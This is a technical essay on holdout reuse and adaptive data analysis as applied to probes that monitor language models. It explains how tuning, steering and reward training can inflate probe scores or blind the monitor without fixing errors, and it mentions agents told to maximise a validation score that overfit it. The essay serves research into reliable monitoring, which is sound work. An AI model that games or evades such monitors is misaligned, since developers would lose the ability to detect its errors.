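A holdout set, the "test set" in Amodei's analogy, is labelled data that developers don't use for fitting. Estimates from it become less reliable as developers reuse it, which is why he advises against consulting interpretability tools too often during a training run. The theory of holdout reuse applies fully to the figures a developer measures for a probe, such as recall, but only partly to the probe's own mistakes.

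### Why one use is safe

Suppose a developer finishes a classifier before looking at the holdout set, which consists of n independent draws from the population of interest. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, then guarantees with probability at least 1 − β that the holdout accuracy is within √(ln(2/β)/(2n)) of the true accuracy. With 10,000 examples and β = 5%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points.

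The guarantee requires the classifier to be independent of the holdout examples. If a developer uses a holdout result to decide what to try next, the next classifier depends on those examples and the guarantee no longer applies to it. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes an extreme case in which two questions are enough to produce a badly wrong estimate. An analyst first asks for the average of a quantity designed so that the last digits of the answer encode the whole data set, then asks what share of the population appears in that data set. The answer is 100% on the holdout set but close to zero in a large and varied population.

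### A classifier built from luck

Ordinary analysis can produce a large error too. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables. They gave each example one of two labels at random, with equal odds, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time.

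Their simulated analyst measured how strongly each variable correlated with the label in the training set and in the holdout set. It kept a variable only if the correlation had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. It then combined up to 500 of these variables into a classifier that gave each one equal weight. The classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets but 50% accurate on fresh data.

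A short calculation reproduces the 63%. A variable with no signal passes both checks with probability 2 × 0.159² = 5.0%, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass. The standard deviation of a correlation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, and the correlations of the variables that pass average 1.53 standard deviations, or 0.0153, in absolute value on the holdout set. For a typical holdout example, the 500 variables push the classifier towards the right label by 500 × 0.0153 = 7.6, and the random variation around that has a standard deviation of √500 = 22.4. The classifier is therefore right with probability Φ(7.6/22.4) = 63%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

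Each variable improves the holdout score slightly by chance, and the classifier adds up 500 of these small gains. The analyst used the holdout set in only two rounds, first to check the variables and then to test the classifier. A developer makes the same mistake by using a probe's test set to choose individual entries of an activation vector.

### How quickly the error grows

The theory usually covers questions whose answers are averages of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy. An analyst asks k questions about n independent examples, and the error is the largest gap between any answer and its true value. Smith gives the following rates, omitting constant factors. The right-hand column shows how much more data the analyst needs to keep the error the same when k rises from 100 to 10,000.

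| Questions and answers | Error | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, plain averages | √(log k / n) | 2 times |
| Adaptive, plain averages | at least √(k / n) in the worst case | at least 100 times |
| Adaptive, separate data for each question | √(k log k / n) | 200 times |
| Adaptive, averages with Gaussian noise added | k^(1/4) / √n | 10 times |
| Adaptive in r rounds, using a specialised method | √(r log k / n) | 2 times, if r stays the same |

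A round is a batch of questions that can depend on answers to earlier batches but not on each other. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), the best safeguard depends largely on the number of rounds. Testing 40 layers together takes one round, just as testing a single layer would, and then picking a threshold for the best layer takes a second.

If the data can take enough different values, some analyst asking k adaptive questions about n data points can force any method into an error of at least about √k/n. For methods whose answers must be close to both the sample average and the true average, the bound rises to k^(1/4)/√n, which adding Gaussian noise achieves. Steinke and Ullman showed in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient method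 can give valid answers to more than about n² adaptive questions.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proved that slower methods can answer far more questions if the data have a limited number of possible values. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) showed that the best such method is nearly optimal if its answers must also be accurate on the sample. Without that requirement, there is still a gap between what the methods achieve and what has been proved impossible.

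These lower bounds apply to the worst possible analyst, who may be trying to overfit. A developer who tunes a probe in good faith will usually overfit much less.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst consult a holdout set many times. The analyst has full access to the training set but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. Its parameters are a tolerance T, a noise level σ and a budget B, which limits how many times it can reveal that a result was overfitted. All its noise comes from Laplace distributions.

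1. Add noise of scale 2σ to T to get a working threshold.
2. When the analyst asks a question, compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. Add fresh noise of scale 4σ to the working threshold, and compare the result with the gap between the two averages.
4. If the gap is smaller, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average with noise of scale σ, reduce the budget by one and draw a new working threshold.
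6. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

With suitable settings, every answer Thresholdout gives is within τ of the true value with probability 1 − β, until the analyst has overfitted B times. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set. When 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. These runs show that the method can work in practice, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover them because they used Gaussian noise and weaker settings than the proof requires.

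### Why the protection works

Thresholdout's guarantee comes from differential privacy, a property that computer scientists developed to protect personal data. A randomized procedure M has this property if changing any single example barely changes the probability of any output. For any two data sets x and x′ that differ in one example, and any set of outputs O,

P(M(x) in O) ≤ e^ε P(M(x′) in O) + δ

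where ε and δ are small. To see why this limits overfitting, let δ be 0 and suppose the analyst chooses a classifier after seeing M's answers. Replacing one holdout example with a fresh draw changes the probability of choosing any given classifier by a factor of at most e^ε. On average, the classifier's accuracy on a holdout example is therefore at most e^ε times its accuracy on an example that M never saw, which is its true accuracy. If ε is 0.05 and true accuracy is 80%, the holdout accuracy averages at most 84.1%.

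This argument also explains the k^(1/4) in the table. Noise of size s gives each answer an ε of about 1/(ns), and k answers together have an ε of about √k/(ns). The total error is roughly the noise plus the overfitting, s + √k/(ns), which is smallest when s is about k^(1/4)/√n.

Short answers protect the holdout set even without added noise. An analyst who has received b bits has seen one of at most 2^b possible sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one next question. If a question fixed in advance has probability β of getting a misleading answer, the probability for the next question is at most 2^b β. Since β falls exponentially as the holdout set's size n grows, a moderate amount of extra data offsets many bits. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate algorithm gives only yes-or-no answers and limits how many times it can answer yes.

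*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) recommends a similar method to scientists. The scientist learns only whether each hypothesis passed on the holdout set, and stops after a few have passed. Almost all the answers are then "no", so the number of failed hypotheses can be exponential in the size of the holdout set.

The next table compares how much data is enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, errors below five percentage points on 100 questions. The figures follow from Hoeffding's inequality and Dwork and colleagues' theorems.

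| Method | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | 1,700 |
| Adaptive, yes-or-no answers with at most ten yeses | 7,800 |
| Adaptive, separate data for each question | 166,000 |
| Thresholdout, with a budget of ten | 55 million |

Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and they sometimes chose simple bounds over tight ones. With those constants, Thresholdout needs less data than separate holdout sets only when there are more than roughly 30,000 questions. For a developer with 100 questions, yes-or-no answers are far more practical.

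### Labelled sets used to tune a probe

Developers often choose a probe's layer and threshold, the n in best-of-n or the strength of steering by trying several values on a labelled set. Reporting the probe's recall on that same set is exactly the holdout reuse that the theory describes. Suppose 20 combinations of layer and threshold all have a true recall of 65%, and the labelled set contains 200 wrong outputs. Each measured recall has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. If the 20 results were independent, the highest would be 71% on average. Neighbouring layers usually make similar mistakes, so the actual overestimate would be smaller.

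AUROC compares pairs of outputs, so it isn't a simple average over examples. The argument about short answers still applies, because SparseValidate accepts any yes-or-no question about the data set, including whether AUROC is above 0.85. A colleague could keep the labels and say only whether each new version of the probe passes that test.

Fresh labels from the base distribution solve this problem completely. After tuning, the developer labels a new sample and measures recall once. In the example, the new estimate would average 65%.

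### The probe's own mistakes

A developer can consult a probe's score again and again, as with a holdout estimate, but the two have different sources of error. A holdout estimate is wrong because the sample happens to differ from the population, and a larger sample reduces the error. A finished probe is a fixed function of the activations. It may overrate confident wording, and it does so by the same amount however often it is used. Relabelling the probe's test set doesn't correct this error.

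Some of a probe's error comes from sampling, because its weights depend on which labelled texts the developer happened to collect. More training data would reduce this error, but it would not remove errors caused by biased labels or by information that a linear probe cannot extract.

The theory also assumes that the holdout examples come from the population the developer wants to know about, but optimized outputs come from a different population than base outputs. If one base output in 1,000 is a wrong answer with a phrase that gets it the best possible probe score, a fresh sample of 1,000 will contain about one such answer, which hardly affects the measured recall. But such an answer will be the result of 1 − 0.999^64 = 6.2% of best-of-64 selections. The developer can find this problem only by labelling optimized outputs.

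For selection, the developer can prepare those labels in advance. If every test prompt comes with 32 labelled answers, the developer can work out which answer best-of-n would return for any n up to 32 and look up whether it is right. The holdout theory then applies, with each prompt counting as one example, so a developer who tunes n on these prompts still needs a fresh set of prompts for the final test. Steering and training, however, produce new text, which needs new labels.

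The argument about short answers also applies to the probe itself, because it requires only that a failure be rare before selection, whatever the cause. Best-of-n has n possible choices, so it can multiply the probability of a failure by at most n, which is the np bound again. The same reasoning applies when a developer uses the probe to choose among finished models. If the probe's results provide three bits of information, they can lead to at most eight different choices, so the developer is at most eight times as likely to choose a model that fools the probe as they would be without using it. Reward training uses thousands of scores, which makes the bound too weak to be useful.

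### Adding noise to probe scores

Noise protects a holdout set in Thresholdout because it hides the influence of individual examples, each of which changes an average over n examples by at most 1/n. Noise of that size would not hide a probe's systematic mistakes, because they affect many outputs in the same direction.

Adding more noise to the scores weakens selection. In the normal model used earlier for the winner's curse, the best of 16 outputs has an average quality of 1.25, and the probe overrates it by 1.25. If the developer adds noise with a variance of 1 to each score before selecting, both figures fall to 1.02. The noise reduces the overrating and the benefit of selection in the same proportion.

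The added noise helps monitoring slightly if the developer keeps the original scores for that purpose. Among the selected outputs, the correlation between original score and quality is 0.59 when the developer selects with the noise and 0.48 without it. Selecting from eight outputs instead of 16, without noise, gives almost the same quality (1.01) as selecting with noise, and a correlation of 0.52. Compared with that option, the noise preserves slightly more of the monitor's value but requires generating twice as many outputs.

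In reward training, noise mostly averages out. Suppose a phrase earns an undeserved reward of 0.1 and the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each reward. Over 10,000 outputs with the phrase and 10,000 without it, the noise in the difference between the average rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.014. The undeserved reward is seven times as large, so training can still favour the phrase.

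### Reuse in practice

In *Preserving Statistical Validity*, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle's machine-learning competitions as clear evidence of overfitting to reused test sets. Two studies from 2019, summarised by Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, were more reassuring. One built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models were less accurate on the new images, but newer models kept most of their improvement over older ones. The other study covered more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

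Bertran and colleagues propose that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, and so can't contain much information about a particular test set. They had AI agents develop models for eight datasets, then gave other agents a description of the method in at most 32 tokens and no access to the validation data. The new agents came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat their previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. But when the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

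Errors from reusing a holdout set can be common even when each is small. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the system accepted the change that scored best on a reused set of 2,000 examples. About 19% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data, yet the final accuracy gain measured on the reused set was only 0.43 percentage points above the true gain of 7.04. The paper's own method reveals only which change it accepts and sets its error limits to cover every possible history of decisions. It accepted no false improvements and gained 7.02 points, so its stricter tests barely reduced the gain, though the experiment covers only one classification task.

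The overfitting may be mild because developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best result so far, which reveals little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports many criteria, because a model can be the best in many different ways. For a fixed number of criteria, the data needed grows with log k, but with √k once there are more than about log k criteria. In deliberate attempts to overfit, the gap between scores on reused and fresh data was about twice as large with several criteria as with one. Developers often judge probes on AUROC, recall and calibration across several tasks, so the reassuring results from single-score leaderboards may not apply.

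Picking the highest score causes bias even if nobody adapts to earlier results. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that this winner's bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 language-model benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowered that score by 0.90 points. Seven of the 13 new records on that benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less than 0.90 points.

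The correction draws a random sample of the tasks, ranks the models again and measures how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. It averages this excess over 5,000 samples and scales the average down to match the size of the full benchmark. When the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and checked them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

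Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the same bias in prompt tuning. On mathematics and law questions, reporting the best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it overstated performance by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. Part of that gap arises because the reference value is based on a rule that spreads its choice over several prompts instead of always taking the best. To correct the bias, they repeatedly split the questions in two, weight the prompts by their scores on one part and measure performance on the other.

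Both remedies would also work for choosing a probe's layer or threshold. The bias could be larger than on these benchmarks, because recall is estimated only from the wrong outputs the developer has labelled, and there may be few of them. If 4% of outputs are wrong, 1,000 labelled outputs include only 40 errors, and a recall estimate of 65% has a standard error of 7.5 points. If the developer then compared 20 independent settings that each had a true recall of 65%, the best would appear to have a recall of about 79%.

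## What steering does to the probe that guides it

Developers who steer a model while it writes often get the steering direction from a probe. Steering edits the model's activations, so it can raise the probe's score without changing a word of the answer, which filtering and best-of-n cannot do. Most experiments have found that steering makes answers only slightly more accurate or no more accurate at all.

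### Adding a direction to an activation

In the usual method, the developer picks a vector v and a strength α, and replaces the activation h with h + αv. As before, a higher score means a better output. A linear probe that reads the changed activation gives

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

The added term α(w·v) doesn't depend on the text, so at that position it shifts the probe scores of right and wrong outputs by the same amount. Their ranking and the AUROC therefore stay the same, but a threshold the developer chose beforehand is now off by that amount.

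*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scales its directions so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation of one class onto the average of the other. Steering from wrong towards right at that strength raises every score by the difference between the two classes' average scores. The table applies this increase to the 1,000 outputs from the filtering example, assuming that their text doesn't change.

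| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 160 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Right outputs flagged | 80 of 800 | 0 of 800 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Alarms fall from 240 to 20, although the number of errors stays the same. Raising the threshold by α(w·v) would restore the original alarms exactly, but only if every output gets the same push. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, for example, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) scale the push with the length of h. Probe scores then rise by different amounts, so the ranking of outputs can change too.

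Another method subtracts α times the component of h along the probe's direction, which turns w·h into (1 − α)(w·h). At α = 1, every output gets the same score. At α = 2, the ranking reverses, so an AUROC of 0.95 at that position would become 0.05. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tried strengths of up to 8 in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

### Setting the score to a target

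Some methods choose the final score instead of the size of the push. For a linear probe with weight vector w and score s, the smallest push that produces a target score t is (t − s)w/‖w‖². MERA (2025) makes such a push only when the predicted error is above a set limit, and only far enough to reach that limit, according to *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025). *LiSeCo* (2024) fits a separate probe at each layer and keeps each probe's score within an allowed region.

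If every output ends up with the same score, the AUROC at that position is 0.5. Removing the information altogether has a similar effect on other linear detectors. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) erased the correctness direction from the activations of five models, and detection AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51.

A limit like MERA's does less damage. If the limit equals the alarm threshold in the example above, the AUROC falls only from 0.93 to 0.91. The 240 outputs that needed a push all end up with a score exactly at the limit. That score is a reason to suspect them, but the monitor can no longer rank them against each other. The system has to compute the original score to work out the push, so a developer can avoid this loss by recording the score before each edit.

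### Other layers and later tokens

Each layer of a typical language model adds its output to the vector it receives, so adding αv at one layer also changes the input to later layers. For a probe with weights u at a later layer, the score changes by α(u·v), plus an amount that depends on how the layers in between respond. This amount varies with the text and can change the ranking. Attention also lets later tokens draw on the steered activations of earlier ones, so a score recorded before the edit at one token may already reflect edits at earlier tokens. In the small looped model Kirin studied, the effect of a push lasted about 32 tokens.

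For a given text, steering doesn't change the activations below the steered layer, so a probe there gives the same score as it would if the unsteered model read the text. But that probe may be less accurate, because correctness was easiest to read between 46% and 75% of the way up the layers in the larger models that Cho and colleagues tested. To get a score from a higher layer without steered activations, a developer can run the finished text through the model again with steering switched off.

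Even in the steered layer, steering may have less effect on a probe that reads a different direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) compared probe weights with differences between class averages in work on medical questions. The two classified errors equally well, but their cosine similarity was only 0.23 to 0.54. If the weight vectors have equal length, steering along one would change a score based on the other by about a quarter to a half as much as a score based on the steered direction.

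In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce differences in speech recognition error rates between groups of speakers by pushing one group's activations towards another's. Their results directly measure how much of a push remains at later layers. In the model Wav2Vec2, pushing men's activations towards women's raised the share of men's recordings that a probe at the next layer classed as female from 8.09% to 99.87%. At the last layer, the share was 39.67% without steering and 40.56% with it. The push had nearly vanished by then, although the probe at that layer is a poor measure of it, since it misclassifies about 40% of men's recordings even without steering. In another model, Whisper, a similar push was still strong at the last layer, where it raised the share from 5.13% to 96.53%.

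A probe at a later layer also has to work on activations unlike those it learned from. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found that linear probes can tell steered activations from unsteered ones, though less reliably in the last few layers. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found that random noise in a code model's activations lowered a correctness probe's AUROC, while the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable. Random noise differs from steering, but the result suggests that a probe can fail on altered activations well before the model does.

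### Letting the probe choose tokens

A probe can also influence which token comes next. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, uses the term "guided decoding" for methods that search for the next token with the best guidance score. With a probe, the system could run the model one step ahead on several likely tokens and favour those that lead to the highest probe scores.

Token-by-token guidance doesn't change the activations for any given text, so the algebra above doesn't apply. The probe's reliability can change only because the system writes different texts, as when a system chooses among finished outputs. But the calibration result for that case doesn't carry over, because token-by-token guidance also depends on the scores of unfinished answers. If guidance multiplied the probability of each finished answer by a factor that depended only on its final score, right and wrong answers with the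 same final score would keep their proportions, and a probe calibrated for that prompt would stay calibrated. If the probe overrates confident openings, however, token-by-token guidance will favour answers that open confidently, including wrong ones whose final scores are no higher than those of more hesitant right answers.

Under steering, small preferences also compound from token to token, as they do when a system selects repeatedly within one output. The limit that protects best-of-n against rare failures is therefore of no practical use for steering.

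### Whether a higher score means fewer errors

The experiments that follow all edit activations. The starkest negative result is in *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, April 2026), which steered seven models at six strengths each. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations. In February, Cho and colleagues had found a modest effect with a different design.

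| | Roy and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, of up to 7 billion parameters, six of them without instruction training | Six instruction-trained models |
| Questions | 500 difficult trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 617 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
| Direction | Difference between class averages | The probe's weights |
| Place | One layer, at the last position before the answer | One layer, at every token |
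| Result | No errors corrected | Error rate in Qwen2-7B fell from 56% to 52% |

The strongest push towards right answers lowered the error rate by about four percentage points compared with no steering, or some 25 questions. The 9.1-point swing that Cho and colleagues emphasise is the difference between that push and the strongest push towards wrong answers, which raised the error rate to 61%. Random and orthogonal directions moved the error rate by less than a point, while the learned direction had effects of 2.8 to 10.0 points across the six models, so the effect is probably real, though small.

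The type of question may explain much of the difference between the studies. A model that repeats a misconception may also have learned the correct answer, and steering could lead it to give that answer instead. But steering along a single direction can't supply a fact that a small model never learned. The number of steered positions may also matter.

Roy and colleagues' finding that steering corrected no errors is also surprising. Their models made about 2,400 errors, so testing six steering strengths gave more than 14,000 chances for a correction, and almost any disturbance that changes answers should fix a few by luck. The steering may have been too weak to change many answers. The probes were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the direction merely correlates with errors or the steering was badly configured.

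In another setting, Liu's experiments rule out missing knowledge and weak steering as reasons for steering to fail. They concern medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly in most samples but gets wrong in some long chains of reasoning. Liu tested 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The three versions that Liu examined more closely changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but the changes did more harm than good. The probe's confidence about a question was uncorrelated with whether steering helped (r = −0.002). Using a probe to choose among ten answers, by contrast, raised accuracy by 5.3 points.

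In other tests on reasoning and code, steering along a probe's direction also helped little or did harm. Yuan and colleagues' probe detected wrong maths solutions with an AUROC of 0.95, but removing its direction raised accuracy by at most four points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller of the two models' accuracy by six. In Miglani and colleagues' code model, programs passed their tests 43.3% of the time without steering, 38.8% when steered towards "pass" and 29.8% when steered towards "fail". They attribute this to a general verdict being too coarse to repair a program, since one failure needs a different loop condition and another a different algorithm.

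MERA is the main counterevidence. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) reports that it achieves notable accuracy gains over several other steering methods, but notes that its design mainly suits supervised tasks, not open-ended text. MERA also leaves outputs with a low predicted error unchanged, which should avoid some of the damage that uniform steering does to correct answers.

### The best direction for reading and the best for pushing

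A probe's weights can be excellent for detecting a property but poor for changing it. Suppose one entry of an activation contains a truth signal plus background variation, and a second entry contains only the background. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the background, so its weights are (1, −1). Right and wrong outputs differ on average only in the first entry, so the difference between their averages points along (1, 0).

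A push of length 1 along the probe's weights raises the score by 1.41 but the truth signal by only 0.71. The same push along the difference between averages raises both by 1. For any linear probe, a push along its own weights raises the score more than any other push of the same length, regardless of its effect on the truth signal.

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker compared reading and steering in three models, using a series of directions that ran from a probe-like direction to the difference in means. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading differed from the best for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the models' preference for true answers over false ones only 21% to 64% as much as the difference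 in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means.

This finding makes the contrast between the two earlier studies more puzzling, because Roy and colleagues used the kind of direction that should steer better. Even a better direction may not be enough. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a tiny model to solve arithmetic puzzles and optimised a steering vector directly to make correct answers more likely. In one of the better results, it fixed 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 3. Steering at more positions mostly spoiled more answers. The gap between reading and steering also appears outside correctness. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, could read from a model's activations whether a gambler's losses were final, but steering along the direction they used to read this didn't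 reliably change the bets the model chose.

### What the monitor shows afterwards

If steering raises the score without correcting the error, a developer who relies on the score will record an improvement that didn't happen. Bourrel and colleagues' steering changed the next-layer probe's classification of nearly every recording, but the share of misrecognised words rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. Liu also trained a nonlinear edit that moved the average activation of wrong answers about halfway to that of right ones. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 right ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points.

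Steering sometimes changes behaviour usefully without making the model more knowledgeable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows that steering a model's confidence changes how often it declines to answer. When Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown" on factual questions, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 points on errors the models made inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors they repeated in most samples.

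Steering changes which errors remain. In the Llama model, repeated errors made up 59% of repeated and inconsistent errors combined before steering and, by the reported rates, about 71% afterwards. Before steering, the probe flagged repeated errors less often than inconsistent ones in all three models, by 21 to 32 points. So its recall on the remaining errors would probably fall even if steering left its readings intact.

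No published study appears to have measured how well a probe detects errors in steered outputs. *VERS* (2026) does read a probe while steering reasoning models, and finds that it fires at 12.1% of the points where steering could act, compared with 10% in unsteered text. But the firing rate doesn't measure whether the probe fires at the right points. Bourrel and colleagues likewise measured how far the scores moved, not whether they still separated good outputs from bad.

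The missing experiment could reuse steered answers that already have correctness labels, such as those from Cho and colleagues' six models. Researchers would compute the probe's AUROC and recall on these answers twice, once from the activations during steering and once from the activations when the unsteered model rereads the same text. The difference would show how much editing the activations damages the monitor. Comparing the second result with the probe's performance on unsteered answers would show how much harder the remaining errors are to detect.

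## Training on a probe that reads a fixed model

If a probe reads the model being trained, training can raise the probe's score by changing the model's activations without improving its text, as steering can. A developer can keep training from changing those activations directly by having the probe read a frozen copy of the original model instead. The model in training writes an answer, the frozen copy processes the finished text, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Prasad and colleagues used this design to train a model to deal with its own false claims, and their detailed results show much about what happens to a monitor.

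### What a frozen reader rules out

When the probe reads a frozen model, its score z depends only on the text τ, so the term for changes in the score of a fixed text is zero in the gradient formula from Goodfire's researchers. The trained model can raise its reward only by changing its words, and a shift in its activations that leaves the text unchanged does not affect the reward.

The probe may still overrate certain kinds of text, and training will make those more common. The frozen copy isn't updated, so if the trained model learns facts that the original lacked, the probe may score true claims badly. The trained model's activations can still drift as a by-product, which matters if the developer later runs the probe on that model to avoid running a second one.

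In an ideal case, the frozen reader preserves more than this suggests. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with a weight β, for moving away from the original model π₀. If the reward is the probe's score and nothing else, the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty is a model that writes each text with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(z(τ)/β)

The exponential factor depends only on the score, so a probe that is calibrated for a single prompt stays calibrated, as it does under best-of-n. Real training only approximates this. A model generalises from one answer to others, so a phrasing that raises the score everywhere can spread faster than knowledge the model has to learn one fact at a time. The probe can also lose calibration if another part of the reward is higher for wrong answers than for right answers with the same score.

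### Teaching a model to correct itself

Prasad and colleagues fitted four probes to the activations of the original Gemma-3-12B. Two detect hallucinations. One of these marks where each factual claim starts and ends, and the other estimates whether the claim is false. The remaining two probes supply rewards, one for corrections and one for retractions. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the labels for all four from about 77,000 long answers.

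During training, as in the best-of-n experiment, the model reconsidered each claim that the detection probes flagged. If it corrected the claim, its reward was the probe's estimate that the correction was good, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions received a smaller reward because they are easier. Standing by the claim received no reward, and an illegible response received a penalty of 0.2. The frozen copy also checked that responses were readable and specific. Training ran for 360 steps of 32,768 responses each, or about 12 million responses.

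Training raised the share of correctly flagged claims that the model fixed or properly retracted from 17% to 52%, with a single response per claim. Best-of-256 without training had reached 34.5%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own written grades made the model hallucinate more.

The paper's headline result, a 58% reduction in false claims, combines training with best-of-32 sampling. The table recalculates this figure from the paper's averages over three seeds.

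| | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after crediting the corrections themselves | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points of improvement remain when the model answers without the probes. They are a side effect of training, since the reward applied to the reconsidered claims and not to the original answers. The number of claims per answer barely changed, so the model didn't gain these points by saying less. The next 35 points arise because a model that has just read a correction in its own answer makes fewer false claims in the rest of it. The last 13 are the false claims that the model dealt with, minus the true ones it spoiled. With the same probes and insertions, the untrained model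 reduced false claims by about 31%, so a little over half of the headline figure required no training.

The trained model almost never stands by a true claim that the monitor has flagged by mistake, whereas the original model did so 37% of the time. It learned this because any acceptable correction earned a reward of at least 0.1, while keeping the claim earned nothing. Little was lost, because the original model stood by false claims about as often (39.5% of those in the data used to fit the probes). But in about 3% of answers with insertions, an early bad correction derailed the rest of the answer. In one answer about a court case, the model ended up repeatedly denying any knowledge of the case.

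### The detection probes after training

The probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. On the trained model's answers, the monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56 with corrections inserted, and 0.88 and 0.61 without them. These figures don't show a decline from 0.94, because AUROC covers all thresholds, while precision and recall were measured at a single threshold, 0.7. The tests also used different data. Validation used the original model's activations and claims marked out by Gemini, while the later test used the trained model's activations and claims marked out by the other probe.

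Prasad and colleagues also ran the whole monitor on the original model at the same threshold, which allows a fairer comparison. The paper's counts give the monitor's recall on the original model and allow an estimate of its precision.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary answers** | | |
| False claims caught | 10.9 of 17.5 | 9.6 of 15.8 |
| Recall | 62% | 61% |
| Precision | 90% | 88% |
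| **Answers with corrections inserted** | | |
| False claims caught | 8.0 of 13.0 | 5.4 of 9.7 |
| Recall | 62% | 56% |
| Precision | 87% | 85% |

On ordinary answers, the monitor works almost as well as before. Precision would have fallen to about 89% even with an unchanged probe, because there were fewer errors to find. With corrections inserted, recall fell by six points, with a drop in all three seeds. Insertion left recall at 62% in the original model, so it doesn't explain the drop on its own. The trained model's better corrections may make it more careful mainly about claims it already represents as doubtful, which are the ones the probe can detect. Changes in the activations could also have lowered recall.

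Errors that the monitor misses also became less common after training, falling from 6.6 to 6.2 per ordinary answer and from 5.0 to 4.3 with insertions. This happened even though the monitor catches a smaller share of the errors that remain.

Training did not reward the model for a good score on the detection probes, so these results are only weak evidence about a probe whose score training does optimize. They do suggest that reinforcement learning need not ruin a probe that is not part of the reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) provides similar evidence, since a probe from the original model kept an AUROC of roughly 0.90 to 0.99 on the activations of trained models.

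### The reward probes after training

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the reward probes work on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses. The chosen responses dealt properly with 55.5% of the false claims when the probes read the original model's activations, and 55.3% when they read the trained model's. A developer can therefore drop the frozen copy of the original model after training and rank responses about equally well.

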